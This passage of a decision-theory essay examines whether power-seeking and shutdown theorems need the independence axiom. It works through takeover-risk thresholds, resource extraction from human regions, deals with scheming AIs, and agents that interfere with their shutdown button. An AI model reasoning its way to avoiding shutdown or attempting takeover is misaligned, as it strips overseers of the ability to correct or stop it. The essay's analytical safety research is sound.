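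The proof doesn't use independence, but the result applies to an agent that violates the axiom only if the agent can carry out its best policy. The result still covers sophisticated choosers when chance plays no part, or when they make a single choice with no later decisions.

### Other routes to the same result

Turner's post *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021) defined relabelled orderings and their orbits much as above. It then used the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to turn each ordering into a utility function, applied the existing results about utility functions, and translated the answer back into orderings. It concluded that orderings satisfying the axioms have the same statistical tendencies as utility functions.

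The basic result doesn't need the translation, since one can relabel an ordering directly whether or not it obeys independence. Turner's post also describes coherence as evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open in the situations the theorems cover. A complete ordering supports the same minimum guarantee. If we already know that an agent is resolute and has such an ordering, learning that it also obeys independence doesn't improve the guarantee, though it may change the exact count.

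*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent optimizes. The paper covers any procedure that takes some setting, such as a utility function, and gives the chance of choosing from A or from B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some relabelling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The same counting argument then applies.

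Their simplest example is a Pac-Man player that can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. A player that picks the best outcome avoids the ghost in four of the six cases, and so does a player that picks the worst. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, always avoids the ghost in two cases and has an even chance of avoiding it in the other four. A player that heads for the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

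For lotteries, Turner and Tadepalli prove a more specific result about procedures that depend only on the expected utility of each option. The argument does not need independence, because the only property of expected utility it uses is that a lottery's score stays the same when we relabel the outcomes in the lottery and in the utility function together. Risk-weighted utility, maximin, and mean utility minus standard deviation also have this property.

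Training methods can also be retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. The reinforcement learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave, so changing the rewards can't redirect it to anything outside. An algorithm that explores better can learn to leave when the rewards favour leaving. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they become more capable. That seems plausible, and it doesn't require the trained agent to satisfy any of the axioms.

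### What the ordering cannot replace

POWER needs more than an ordering because it averages values across agents with different goals. Even the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't supply a common scale, since each agent's utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit. In the Markov setting, the rewards supply the scale. One could average risk-weighted values instead of expected ones, but they would still need a common scale.

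Losing this number would matter more if agents always chose the action that leads to more POWER, but they don't. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state from which the agent can reach any of three end states, and another leads more directly to two of them. With independent random rewards, the first route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the second to one with 2/3. Yet the first route is optimal only a third of the time, when the end state that the second can't reach has the highest reward. The rest of the time, the second route reaches the best end state sooner.

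The original theorems consider only policies that don't randomize. This relies on a standard result that every reward function has an optimal policy of this kind, and that result requires that a mixture is never worth more than the better of its parts. An agent with r(p) = √p can strictly prefer a coin toss between two options to either one alone, so its best policy might be one the theorems don't consider.

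Adding randomized policies repairs most of the argument. If φ maps every lottery in A into B, it also maps every mixture of lotteries in A to a mixture of lotteries in B. But randomizing creates infinitely many options, so we also need continuity, or a similar condition, to guarantee that one of them is best. The agent's favourite policy may also be to toss a coin between shutting down and staying on, which belongs to neither set.

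The Markov setting also assumes that rewards add up over time. In the long run, an agent that divides its time equally between two states averages their rewards, which is also what it would expect to get by tossing a coin and settling in one of them. Expected utility justifies averaging over the coin toss, but averaging over time requires additive reward. Additivity allows some theorems to exclude policies such as alternating forever between two states, since settling in the better one is always at least as good. An agent that likes variety could prefer to alternate while obeying all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. To cover such an agent, we have to count every pattern of visits or treat whole histories as outcomes.

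Unlike counting within an orbit, claiming that "a randomly built agent has a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown" requires a view about which goals are likely. For an expected utility maximizer with four outcomes, setting the best at 1 and the worst at 0 leaves two numbers to specify. Without independence, the agent needs a score for every lottery, and there is no obvious way to spread probability evenly over the possible scores. The orbit result still gives a minimum probability if every relabelling is equally likely. The next section covers models by Gallow and by Tarsney, which make stronger assumptions about the goals an agent might have. Tarsney's definition of power closely resembles that of Turner and colleagues.

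### Resources in neglected regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives an earlier model, which follows one agent in a universe divided into regions rather than counting possible agents. The agent can use resources from a single pool in any region, and its total utility is the sum of separate utilities for each region's final state. The paper calls a strategy a "cheap lunch" if it recovers all the resources it uses and also gains new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

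Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region. If a plan there yields more resources than it uses, and needs only resources that the agent isn't using elsewhere, carrying it out never makes the agent worse off. If the extra resources allow a better result in the other regions, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region the agent doesn't care about. So an agent that is indifferent to the region where people live won't necessarily leave them alone.

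The effect of every action in this model is certain, so the results don't need the independence axiom. They also don't need utilities to add up across regions. The agent only needs a complete ordering over final states of the universe that doesn't depend on the state of the neglected region.

Adding utilities across regions does matter for a further result, about regions the agent cares about. If the best and worst states of a region differ in utility by at most c, the agent will still extract resources from it when this brings a total gain of more than c. Stating the result this way assumes that a loss in one region can be subtracted from a gain in another. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee that, because an agent could value one region's state more or less depending on what happens in the others.

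### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many relabellings, which is a weakness of counting them all. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level might have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level.

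They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and assume it can't return to any state it saw in training. Swapping the rewards of unseen states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training. If the agent can reach n states that it could keep revisiting forever, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

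The proof assumes non-negative rewards, which add up over time, and a high discount rate. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the reward for a state it revisits many times. So if shutdown was optimal, swapping the two rewards makes staying on better. A ranking can replace the rewards in this argument if the outcome is just where the agent ends up. There are then n + 1 destinations, and shutdown comes first in one out of every n + 1 strict rankings.

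Independence matters here in a less obvious way, because swapping the values of unseen outcomes must not change which behaviour was best in training. The swap can't change this for an expected utility maximizer. But suppose a resolute risk-weighted agent treats training and deployment as parts of one large gamble. In the Allais tree, let the choice in the 11% branch be the training and the other 89% lead to an unseen outcome. The p² agent takes the million in training if that outcome is worth as much as $1 million, but gambles if it is worth nothing. Swapping the values of two unseen outcomes can therefore make a goal incompatible with the training.

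This problem disappears if the agent treats each episode as a separate decision. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals, which is probably a bigger simplification than assuming expected utility.

### When the outcomes are histories

The tendency to avoid shutdown depends on how we describe outcomes. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of four steps. If it presses the left button first, its screen goes dark permanently and its later presses do nothing. If it presses the right button first, the screen shows how many times it presses right in the remaining three steps.

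| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes after the screen goes dark | Outcomes with the screen on | Strict rankings whose top outcome has a dark screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 8 | 1 in 9 |
| The images and every button press | 8 | 8 | 1 in 2 |

In the last row, the agent's preferences are over action-observation histories, which record everything it does as well as everything it sees. The agent can press the dead buttons in eight sequences, and each counts as a separate outcome. A relabelling can therefore swap the eight histories where the screen is dark with the eight where it is on, so neither set can have a majority.

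Turner's post concludes that knowing an agent has coherent preferences over such histories doesn't help predict what it will do. This is Shah's point about the twitching robot, reached by counting. Independence makes no difference because the example involves no chance and the rankings already split evenly.

But the even split relies on the agent still acting after the screen goes dark. If shutdown stopped it from pressing buttons, there would be one history after shutdown and eight otherwise, and most rankings would again favour staying on. The result also concerns preferences that could rank the histories in any order, but a developer who wants a machine to win games or cure diseases will mostly reward what happens in the world. The even split is therefore a weak reason to expect harmless behaviour from real systems.

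### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the claim behind the worry about AI, which is that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Avoiding shutdown would make an agent with dangerous aims harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the agent has such aims. POWER is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which could include saving the whales.

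Another objection replaces the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are ten dream states and three outcomes outside, a dream state comes first in 10 out of every 13 strict rankings. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would enter Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, but then counting states is also a poor guide to its preferences about shutdown.

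The Dreamland objection seems to be the most serious one for the counting method, since the method also gives different answers in the button example when the same machine is described differently. The objection applies equally to agents that obey independence and agents that don't, because both counts use only a ranking.

Thorstad also doubts that relabellings tell us much about the agents people will build. Someone who slightly values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her could not easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions greatly increases the number of bad relabellings without making the person more likely to have bad values. Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial answer, because it considers only goals that fit the training. It doesn't explain why training would be equally likely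 to produce each of those goals.

None of these objections concerns independence. Thorstad mentions that many arguments may be wrong to model agents as optimizing goals, often by maximizing expected utility, but doesn't pursue the point. An earlier, longer version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), comes closer. It suggests that risk aversion of the kind Buchak describes, or a bounded utility function, could make an agent less willing to take resources from people for use elsewhere.

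Risk aversion changes nothing in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where every result is certain. When results are uncertain, it can make an agent more or less likely to take resources. Suppose that leaving the human region alone is worth 1 to the agent, and that taking the region's resources would give it a 50% chance of something worth 3 elsewhere. An expected utility maximizer values this gamble at 1.5 and takes the resources, while the p² agent values it at 0.75 and leaves the region alone.

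Now suppose the agent already has a 90% chance of getting something worth 6, and taking the region's resources would make getting it certain. The expected utility maximizer leaves the region alone, because 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is more than 6. The p² agent values leaving it alone at 1 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.86, so it takes the resources. An agent that places no value on the region takes the resources in both examples, whichever rule it follows.

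## How likely and how strong is the pull toward power when goals are unknown?

The counting theorems guarantee only that at least half of the relabelled goals in each orbit favour keeping options open. To say more, we have to assume something about how likely different goals are. Gallow makes such an assumption in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) for an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose goals are drawn at random.

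Sia assigns a value to each way the world might turn out and maximizes expected utility. Gallow assumes that every outcome has the same average value, that values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it, and that knowing how much Sia values one outcome doesn't help predict how much Sia values the others. Each outcome includes which option Sia chose, so two options never lead to the same outcome.

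With two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are, because flipping all of Sia's values around the average reverses the preference, and the flipped values are as likely as the originals. With three or more options, Sia is more likely to prefer some than others.

### Leaving less to chance

An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If each value has a standard deviation of σ, the sum has a standard deviation of σ√(ΣP²), where the P's are the probabilities. This equals σ for a sure outcome, about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.1σ for an even spread over a hundred. An option that averages over many outcomes therefore tends to have an expected utility closer to the middle, so it is less likely to have the highest or the lowest.

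Gallow proves that if the values follow a normal distribution, the less an option leaves to chance, the more likely Sia is to choose it. This bias is limited, because Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one of n options. With three options, that minimum is 25%.

The following example, which is not in Gallow's paper, shows that these results depend on expected utility. An agent can choose A, B, or a fair lottery between C and D. Its utilities for the four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With no bias among the three options, the lottery would be best a third of the time, or 8/24.

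| Rule | Chance that the lottery beats A | Chance that the lottery is the best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1/2 | 7/24 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 5/12 | 5.25/24 |
| Maximin | 1/3 | 4/24 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = √p | about 0.57 | about 8.8/24 |
| Best case only | 2/3 | 12/24 |

If the lottery is worth x, the chance that A and B are both worth less is x², so the last column is the average of x². Under expected utility, x has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/24, so the average of x² is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24. A maximin agent picks the lottery only if C and D are the top two of the four outcomes, which has probability 1/6. An agent that looks only at the best case picks the lottery whenever C or D is the top outcome, which has probability 1/2.

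A risk-weighted agent picks the lottery with probability (1 + w + w²)/6, where w = r(1/2) is the weight on the better prize. The bias against the lottery disappears when w is about 0.618 and reverses above that. The √p agent, with a weight of 0.71, is biased toward the lottery, although it never takes a stochastically dominated option. Gallow's other two results also fail, because the p² agent doesn't treat the lottery and A evenly and picks the lottery only 21.9% of the time, less than the 25% minimum.

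One part of the bias remains without the independence axiom. Gallow also describes a decision in which Sia can either bring about any outcome for certain or take an option that might lead to any of them. The outcomes don't include which option Sia chose. By stochastic dominance, getting the best outcome for certain is at least as good as taking the uncertain option, so no agent that respects dominance strictly prefers the uncertain option to all the others.

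It is hard to say what this implies about power. Gallow sees no general reason why Sia would leave less to chance by gathering resources or improving its own mind. Gallow suspects that improving its mind would leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what a smarter Sia would choose.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow's case for desire preservation starts from a decision that involves no chance. Sia can keep her present desires and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. She cares about three possible results: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with the new ones. She changes her desires only if she likes a with the new desires best. If the values she assigns to the three results all come from the same distribution, that happens a third of the time, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

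The bias toward later choices has a similar source. Suppose a different prize is available each day, and taking one ends the game. With ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so she waits nine times out of ten. Both arguments depend only on a ranking of outcomes, so the probabilities are the same for an agent that violates independence.

A bias toward having choices can favor risking death over staying safe. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stop and be safe or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death, and that she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so Gallow concludes that Sia is more likely to play than to stop.

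This example involves chance, so the decision rule matters again. Suppose there are at most two rounds and five possible results: stopping at once, dying in the first round, stopping after the first round, dying in the second, and surviving both. If the utilities of these results are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an expected utility maximizer plays 63% of the time and a maximin agent 38%. Even with more rounds, the maximin agent never plays more than 50% of the time, because it values playing no more than dying in the first round, and it prefers dying in the first round to stopping at once only half the time.

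### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney defines power by the set of lotteries that an agent can reach from a given point in a decision tree. One point gives more power than another if its set contains all the lotteries in the other's set and at least one more. His "random agent" maximizes expected utility, and its utility function can be drawn from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

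His strongest result concerns a larger set that extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can take any lottery in the smaller set and slightly adjust its probabilities however it likes. Almost every random agent strictly prefers the larger set, because the agent can start with the best lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

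That improvement is a case of stochastic dominance, so the p² agent strictly prefers the larger set too. It would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. A maximin agent might not, because a slightly better chance of a good outcome doesn't necessarily improve the worst case.

Tarsney proves that a random agent is still more likely than not to choose the larger set of options when it merely contains the smaller one, as when an agent that can already choose X or Y might also gain access to Z. This proof requires expected utility.

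| Lottery | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Y | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Z | 36% | 44% | 20% |

An expected utility maximizer with utilities of 0.4 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C scores X and Y at 0.34 each and Z at 0.344, so it benefits from having Z. No p² agent benefits from having Z, whatever its utilities. For A, B, C or any pair of them, the square of Z's probability is lower than the average of the squares for X and Y. Z's score is therefore below the average of X's and Y's scores, so it can't beat both.

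Tarsney explains that an expected utility maximizer chooses from "a fixed ranking of subtrees", where a subtree is everything that can follow from a given point. It can rank them without considering the rest of the tree. A resolute risk-weighted agent can't, because its preference between $1 million and the Allais gamble depends on what the rest of the tree offers.

If an agent has no fixed ranking of positions, we can't assume that whichever of two positions it prefers in one situation is the one it will prefer elsewhere. The result about sets that extend in every direction still holds for the resolute agent, because replacing the lottery in one branch with a dominating one also improves the tree as a whole. The result can fail for a sophisticated agent, which sometimes gives up options to stop its later self from using them.

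The fixed ranking can also fail for an agent that maximizes expected utility, if someone predicts its choices. In one of Gallow's examples, a perfect predictor gives Sia 100 paperclips in advance if it foresees that she will later hand one over. Because Sia treats her choices as evidence of the prediction, she would hand over the paperclip if she didn't know the prediction, but not once she knew it. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and ends up with 9, while a resolute Sia gives up nothing for ignorance and ends up with 99.

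### Why power can't rank every choice

Tarsney also compares sets that match only after relabelling, as the orbit theorems do. He argues that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set or a relabelled copy of it. This holds if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, but not in general. Suppose lottery X makes outcome A most likely, then B, then C, and lottery Y gives A's probability to B, B's to C and C's to A. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest prefers X if that outcome is A, and Y if it is B or C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, the agent has a two-thirds chance of preferring Y.

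Even with that restriction, many positions can't be compared. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a four-outcome version of his example, the agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

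An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, since this raises its chance of a good result from 5/6 to 1. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise the chance of that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. These preferences follow from stochastic dominance alone, so the problem isn't limited to agents that maximize expected utility.

Attitudes to risk can also decide the choice. If the outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, ruling out the worst and making the best more likely both have an expected utility of 2. The p² agent values these options at about 1.56 and 1.39, so it rules out the worst. The √p agent values them at about 2.39 and 2.44, so it makes the best more likely. We would need to know how an agent treats probabilities, as well as what it wants, to say which position gives it more useful power.

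Absolute power is an exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome for certain can guarantee its favourite, and no rule that respects stochastic dominance ranks any lottery above that. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative about AIs in a world where many agents limit each other's power.

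### How much risk an agent would take

An AI that wants absolute power may still decline to try for it. Suppose an AI's final situation has a utility of 0.6 if it cooperates with people, 1 if it attempts a takeover and succeeds, and 0 if it attempts one and fails. The table shows how likely success must be before the AI prefers to attempt a takeover, and how much it values one more percentage point of success near 0% and near 100%.

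| Rule | Chance of success needed | Value of going from 1% to 2% | Value of going from 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | above 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | above 77.5% | 0.0003 | 0.0197 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = √p | above 36% | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Average of the worst 10% of cases | above 96% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Maximin | certainty | 0 | 0 |

Financial analysts call the fourth rule conditional value-at-risk. It violates independence because it ignores what happens in the luckiest 90% of cases. Developers already use it to train language models to produce severely harmful text only rarely. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose risk aversion users can adjust after training. In this kind of training, the rule applies to how harmful the text is, so the training doesn't show that the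 model would treat its own prospects the same way.

The p² agent needs better odds than an expected utility maximizer before it attempts a takeover, but once its chance of success is above 50%, it places more value on a small improvement in that chance. It values going from 98% to 99% about 66 times as much as going from 1% to 2%. Suppose that disarming the last rival would raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%, but would also lower its utility by 0.015 whatever happens. An expected utility maximizer values the improvement at 0.01 and leaves the rival alone, while the p² agent values it at 0.0197 and disarms the rival.

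Tarsney leaves it to future research to calculate how often an agent with random goals would seek power when the attempt might fail and leave it much worse off. For a rough estimate, suppose cooperation leads to one outcome and a successful takeover lets the agent choose among nine others. The utilities of these ten outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and failure has utility 0. The best of the nine has an average utility of 0.9, so the agent attempts a takeover with probability 0.9 × r(s), where s is its chance of success.

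| Chance of success | Expected utility | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p | Worst 10% of cases | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 23% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 89% | 88% | 90% | 81% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The number nine is arbitrary, and Thorstad's objection to counting states applies to it, but the differences between the columns don't depend much on the exact number. The decision rule matters a lot when a takeover is a gamble, but not when success is certain, because the agent then only has to rank outcomes.

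### Why one choice can't reveal a violation

Suppose an AI turns down a takeover with a 70% chance of success. It might be the p² agent, which needs a 77.5% chance, or an expected utility maximizer that values cooperation at 0.75 instead of 0.6. Watching it choose at many different odds wouldn't settle which kind of agent it is, since an expected utility maximizer that values cooperation at 0.775 would make all the same choices as the p² agent.

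To find a violation, we have to compare choices in which both options share an extra chance of something. The common-ratio test wouldn't reveal one, because scaling both chances by the same factor also scales their squares by a common factor, which leaves the p² agent's preference unchanged.

Adding a shared chance of success does expose it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an ally with the same goals takes over first, which gives the AI its best outcome whatever it has decided. The AI commits to a policy before learning whether this happens. For the p² agent, cooperating is now worth 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and planning a takeover is worth (0.5 + 0.5s)². It prefers the takeover if s is above about 67%, so it now accepts a takeover attempt with a 70% chance of success, which it turned down before. An expected utility maximizer's threshold stays the same, whatever value it places on cooperation.

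### Paying AIs to cooperate

Several researchers have proposed offering AIs rewards for not rebelling. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, point out that a powerful AI that always wants much more would ignore a modest offer and try to take over. They therefore focus on early AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but could help people stop later AIs.

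*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes making such deals cheaper by training AIs to be risk-averse about resources. If an AI's utility is proportional to its resources and it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AIs to approximate the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, so its utility never exceeds 1 however rich it becomes.

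Suppose this AI thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay. An offer of about $394 would then be enough for it to cooperate. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. If its utility function were 10,000 times less risk-averse, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million.

This kind of risk aversion satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Violating independence would not have the same effect. An AI whose utility was proportional to resources and that weighted probabilities by r(p) = p² would want more than 25% of the universe if it were certain to receive it, and about 96% if it thought its chance of receiving it was 51%. The deals are cheap because the recommended utility function levels off. Adding the same probability weighting to that function would lower the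 price only from $394 to about $325.

Thornley and MacAskill give several reasons for preferring their utility function to risk-weighted utility. One is that an AI that satisfies the axioms can't be exploited by the usual money pumps, so it has less cause to reason its way out of its preferences. This is a weak argument against a resolute agent, which avoids the money pumps without changing its ranking of lotteries.

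A better reason is that an AI with their utility function makes the same choices regardless of any unrelated gains or losses it expects. Trainers can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is. With the p² agent, an unrelated coin toss can reverse a choice, as it does with the Allais lotteries. If the recommended AI turns down a bet, it also turns down any number of independent copies of that bet. The p² agent in the earlier betting example refused a single bet but accepted a policy of betting a hundred times.

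The recommended AI can care intensely about security too. To avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of something as bad as losing $2,000, it would give up a near-certain gain of any size. Thornley and MacAskill argue that this wouldn't lead it to seize power to prevent disasters, because it cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing one. They add a separate 20% risk of catastrophe to their example. Attempting a takeover cuts that risk to 10%, because a successful one would prevent the catastrophe. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20%, but the AI would probably have its payment to spend on making things better, so the risk of a catastrophe it can do nothing about is only 9.8%, and it still cooperates.

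These deals stop working once an AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Risk-averse AIs* also objected that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence an AI had handed over in a deal, and that companies might keep retraining their models until none of them accepted a deal.

### What training and testing show so far

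In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil the recommended utility function in four open models. They described a risk-averse character in a short document, then trained each model to respond as it would with that document in its prompt. The test questions offer a "cooperate" option, with a good chance of a moderate payment, and often a "rebel" option, with a lower chance of a much larger payment.

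In one question, the model has $70,000 and can take either an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, losing everything otherwise. Under the recommended utility function, the option with the smaller prize is better. A p² agent with utility proportional to money values the two options at about $2,500 and $514,000, so it picks the larger prize, as a risk-neutral agent does. The question therefore tests whether the model's utility function levels off, not whether the model is cautious about probabilities.

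Training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. The Gemma models' risk aversion carried over strongly to decisions about computing time, but more weakly to decisions about saving lives or another person's money. One Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. Training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. According to Dhoot and colleagues, earlier work by Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over only partly to astronomically high ones. A real chance to take over the world would be a far bigger step than any of these tests.

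Without such training, most new models are becoming less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a smaller number for sure. The gamble was worth 7.57 tokens to GPT-4.1, 9.29 to GPT-5.1 and 9.49 to GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. In other tests, details such as legal constraints had surprisingly little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all.

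Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds and note that they can't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values additional tokens. The difference affects which deals a model would accept. GPT-4.1's answer fits an agent whose utility is proportional to tokens and which gives a 50% chance a weight of about 0.38. If that held at every scale, the agent would give up an even chance of the whole universe only for a guaranteed share of at least about 38%. The answer also fits an expected utility maximizer with the kind of utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend. That agent would prefer 14 guaranteed tokens to an even chance of winning more, however many more were offered.

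## Do the arguments that agents resist shutdown need independence?

Being able to switch off an AI lets people correct its mistakes, but only if the AI doesn't interfere with the switch. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined a broader version of this problem for agents that maximize expected utility. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes that paper's results as "straightforward consequences of expected utility maximization".

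*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves three theorems from weaker conditions, which makes it easier to see what independence contributes. Its outcomes are trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, including when the agent shuts down.

### What the theorems assume

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. The agent's choice affects only the chance that the button is pressed. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will try to cause it if it prefers shutdown.

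The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in each case. If its ordering is complete, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 comparisons between a short life and a long one.

The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes sacrifice something they value to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care about surviving for an extra day on which it discovers nothing. It will then give up 50 facts today to avoid shutting down before it can discover the 101.

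| Condition | In plain words | Theorems | Relation to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options don't affect a preference between two lotteries | All | Unrelated, despite its name |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in circles, and ties carry over | All | Unrelated |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account | First | Unrelated |
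| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button | First | Unrelated |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good parts of a lottery doesn't change its rank | First | Equivalent to the part about ties |
| Better Chances | An agent that prefers X to Y prefers more chance of X and less of Y | First | Weaker |
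| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | Second, Third | Unrelated |
| Pareto Indifference | Trajectories with the same utility at each step and the same shutdown time are equally good | Third | Unrelated |
| Patience | The agent will give up some utility now for enough utility later | Third | Unrelated |

Better Chances is the condition that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it ranks any mixture of the two between them. Dekel's and Chew's theories can satisfy this condition while violating independence, but the p² agent violates Better Chances.

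If we add completeness and continuity, and there are finitely many trajectories, the two conditions about mixtures together imply that the agent maximizes expected utility. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between each trajectory and some lottery over the best and worst trajectories. The condition about ties lets us replace each trajectory in a lottery with its equivalent, which leaves some chance of the best trajectory and otherwise the worst. By Better Chances, the agent prefers a higher chance of the best. That chance is the original lottery's expected utility when the best trajectory has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

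### Giving up independence doesn't solve the problem

If staying on is certain to lead to a better trajectory than shutdown, preventing the button from being pressed stochastically dominates leaving it alone. The p² agent will therefore interfere with the button, as an expected utility maximizer would. The same is true if staying on leads to a lottery that stochastically dominates shutdown.

The two agents can behave differently when staying on is a gamble. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent, and staying on gives it an even chance of 5 or 0.

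| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to prevent the pressing | 50% | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Leave the button alone | 90% | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Press the button | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The p² agent values staying on for certain at 1.25, so it prefers that to shutdown and would rule out shutdown completely if it could. But it presses its own button, because it dislikes the mixtures it would get from the other two actions.

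An agent with r(p) = √p may like such mixtures. If shutdown is worth 1 and staying on gives an even chance of 1.5 or 0, the agent most prefers a 60% chance of shutdown. It leaves the button alone if people are 60% likely to press it, but otherwise it has a reason to move that probability toward 60%. Violating independence changes when these agents interfere, but doesn't reliably stop them from interfering.

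The Second and Third Theorems don't use independence, since they can compare trajectories that involve no chance. Completeness matters much more to both. Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and that would clearly keep the agent shutdownable if violated, but suggested that completeness might be one.

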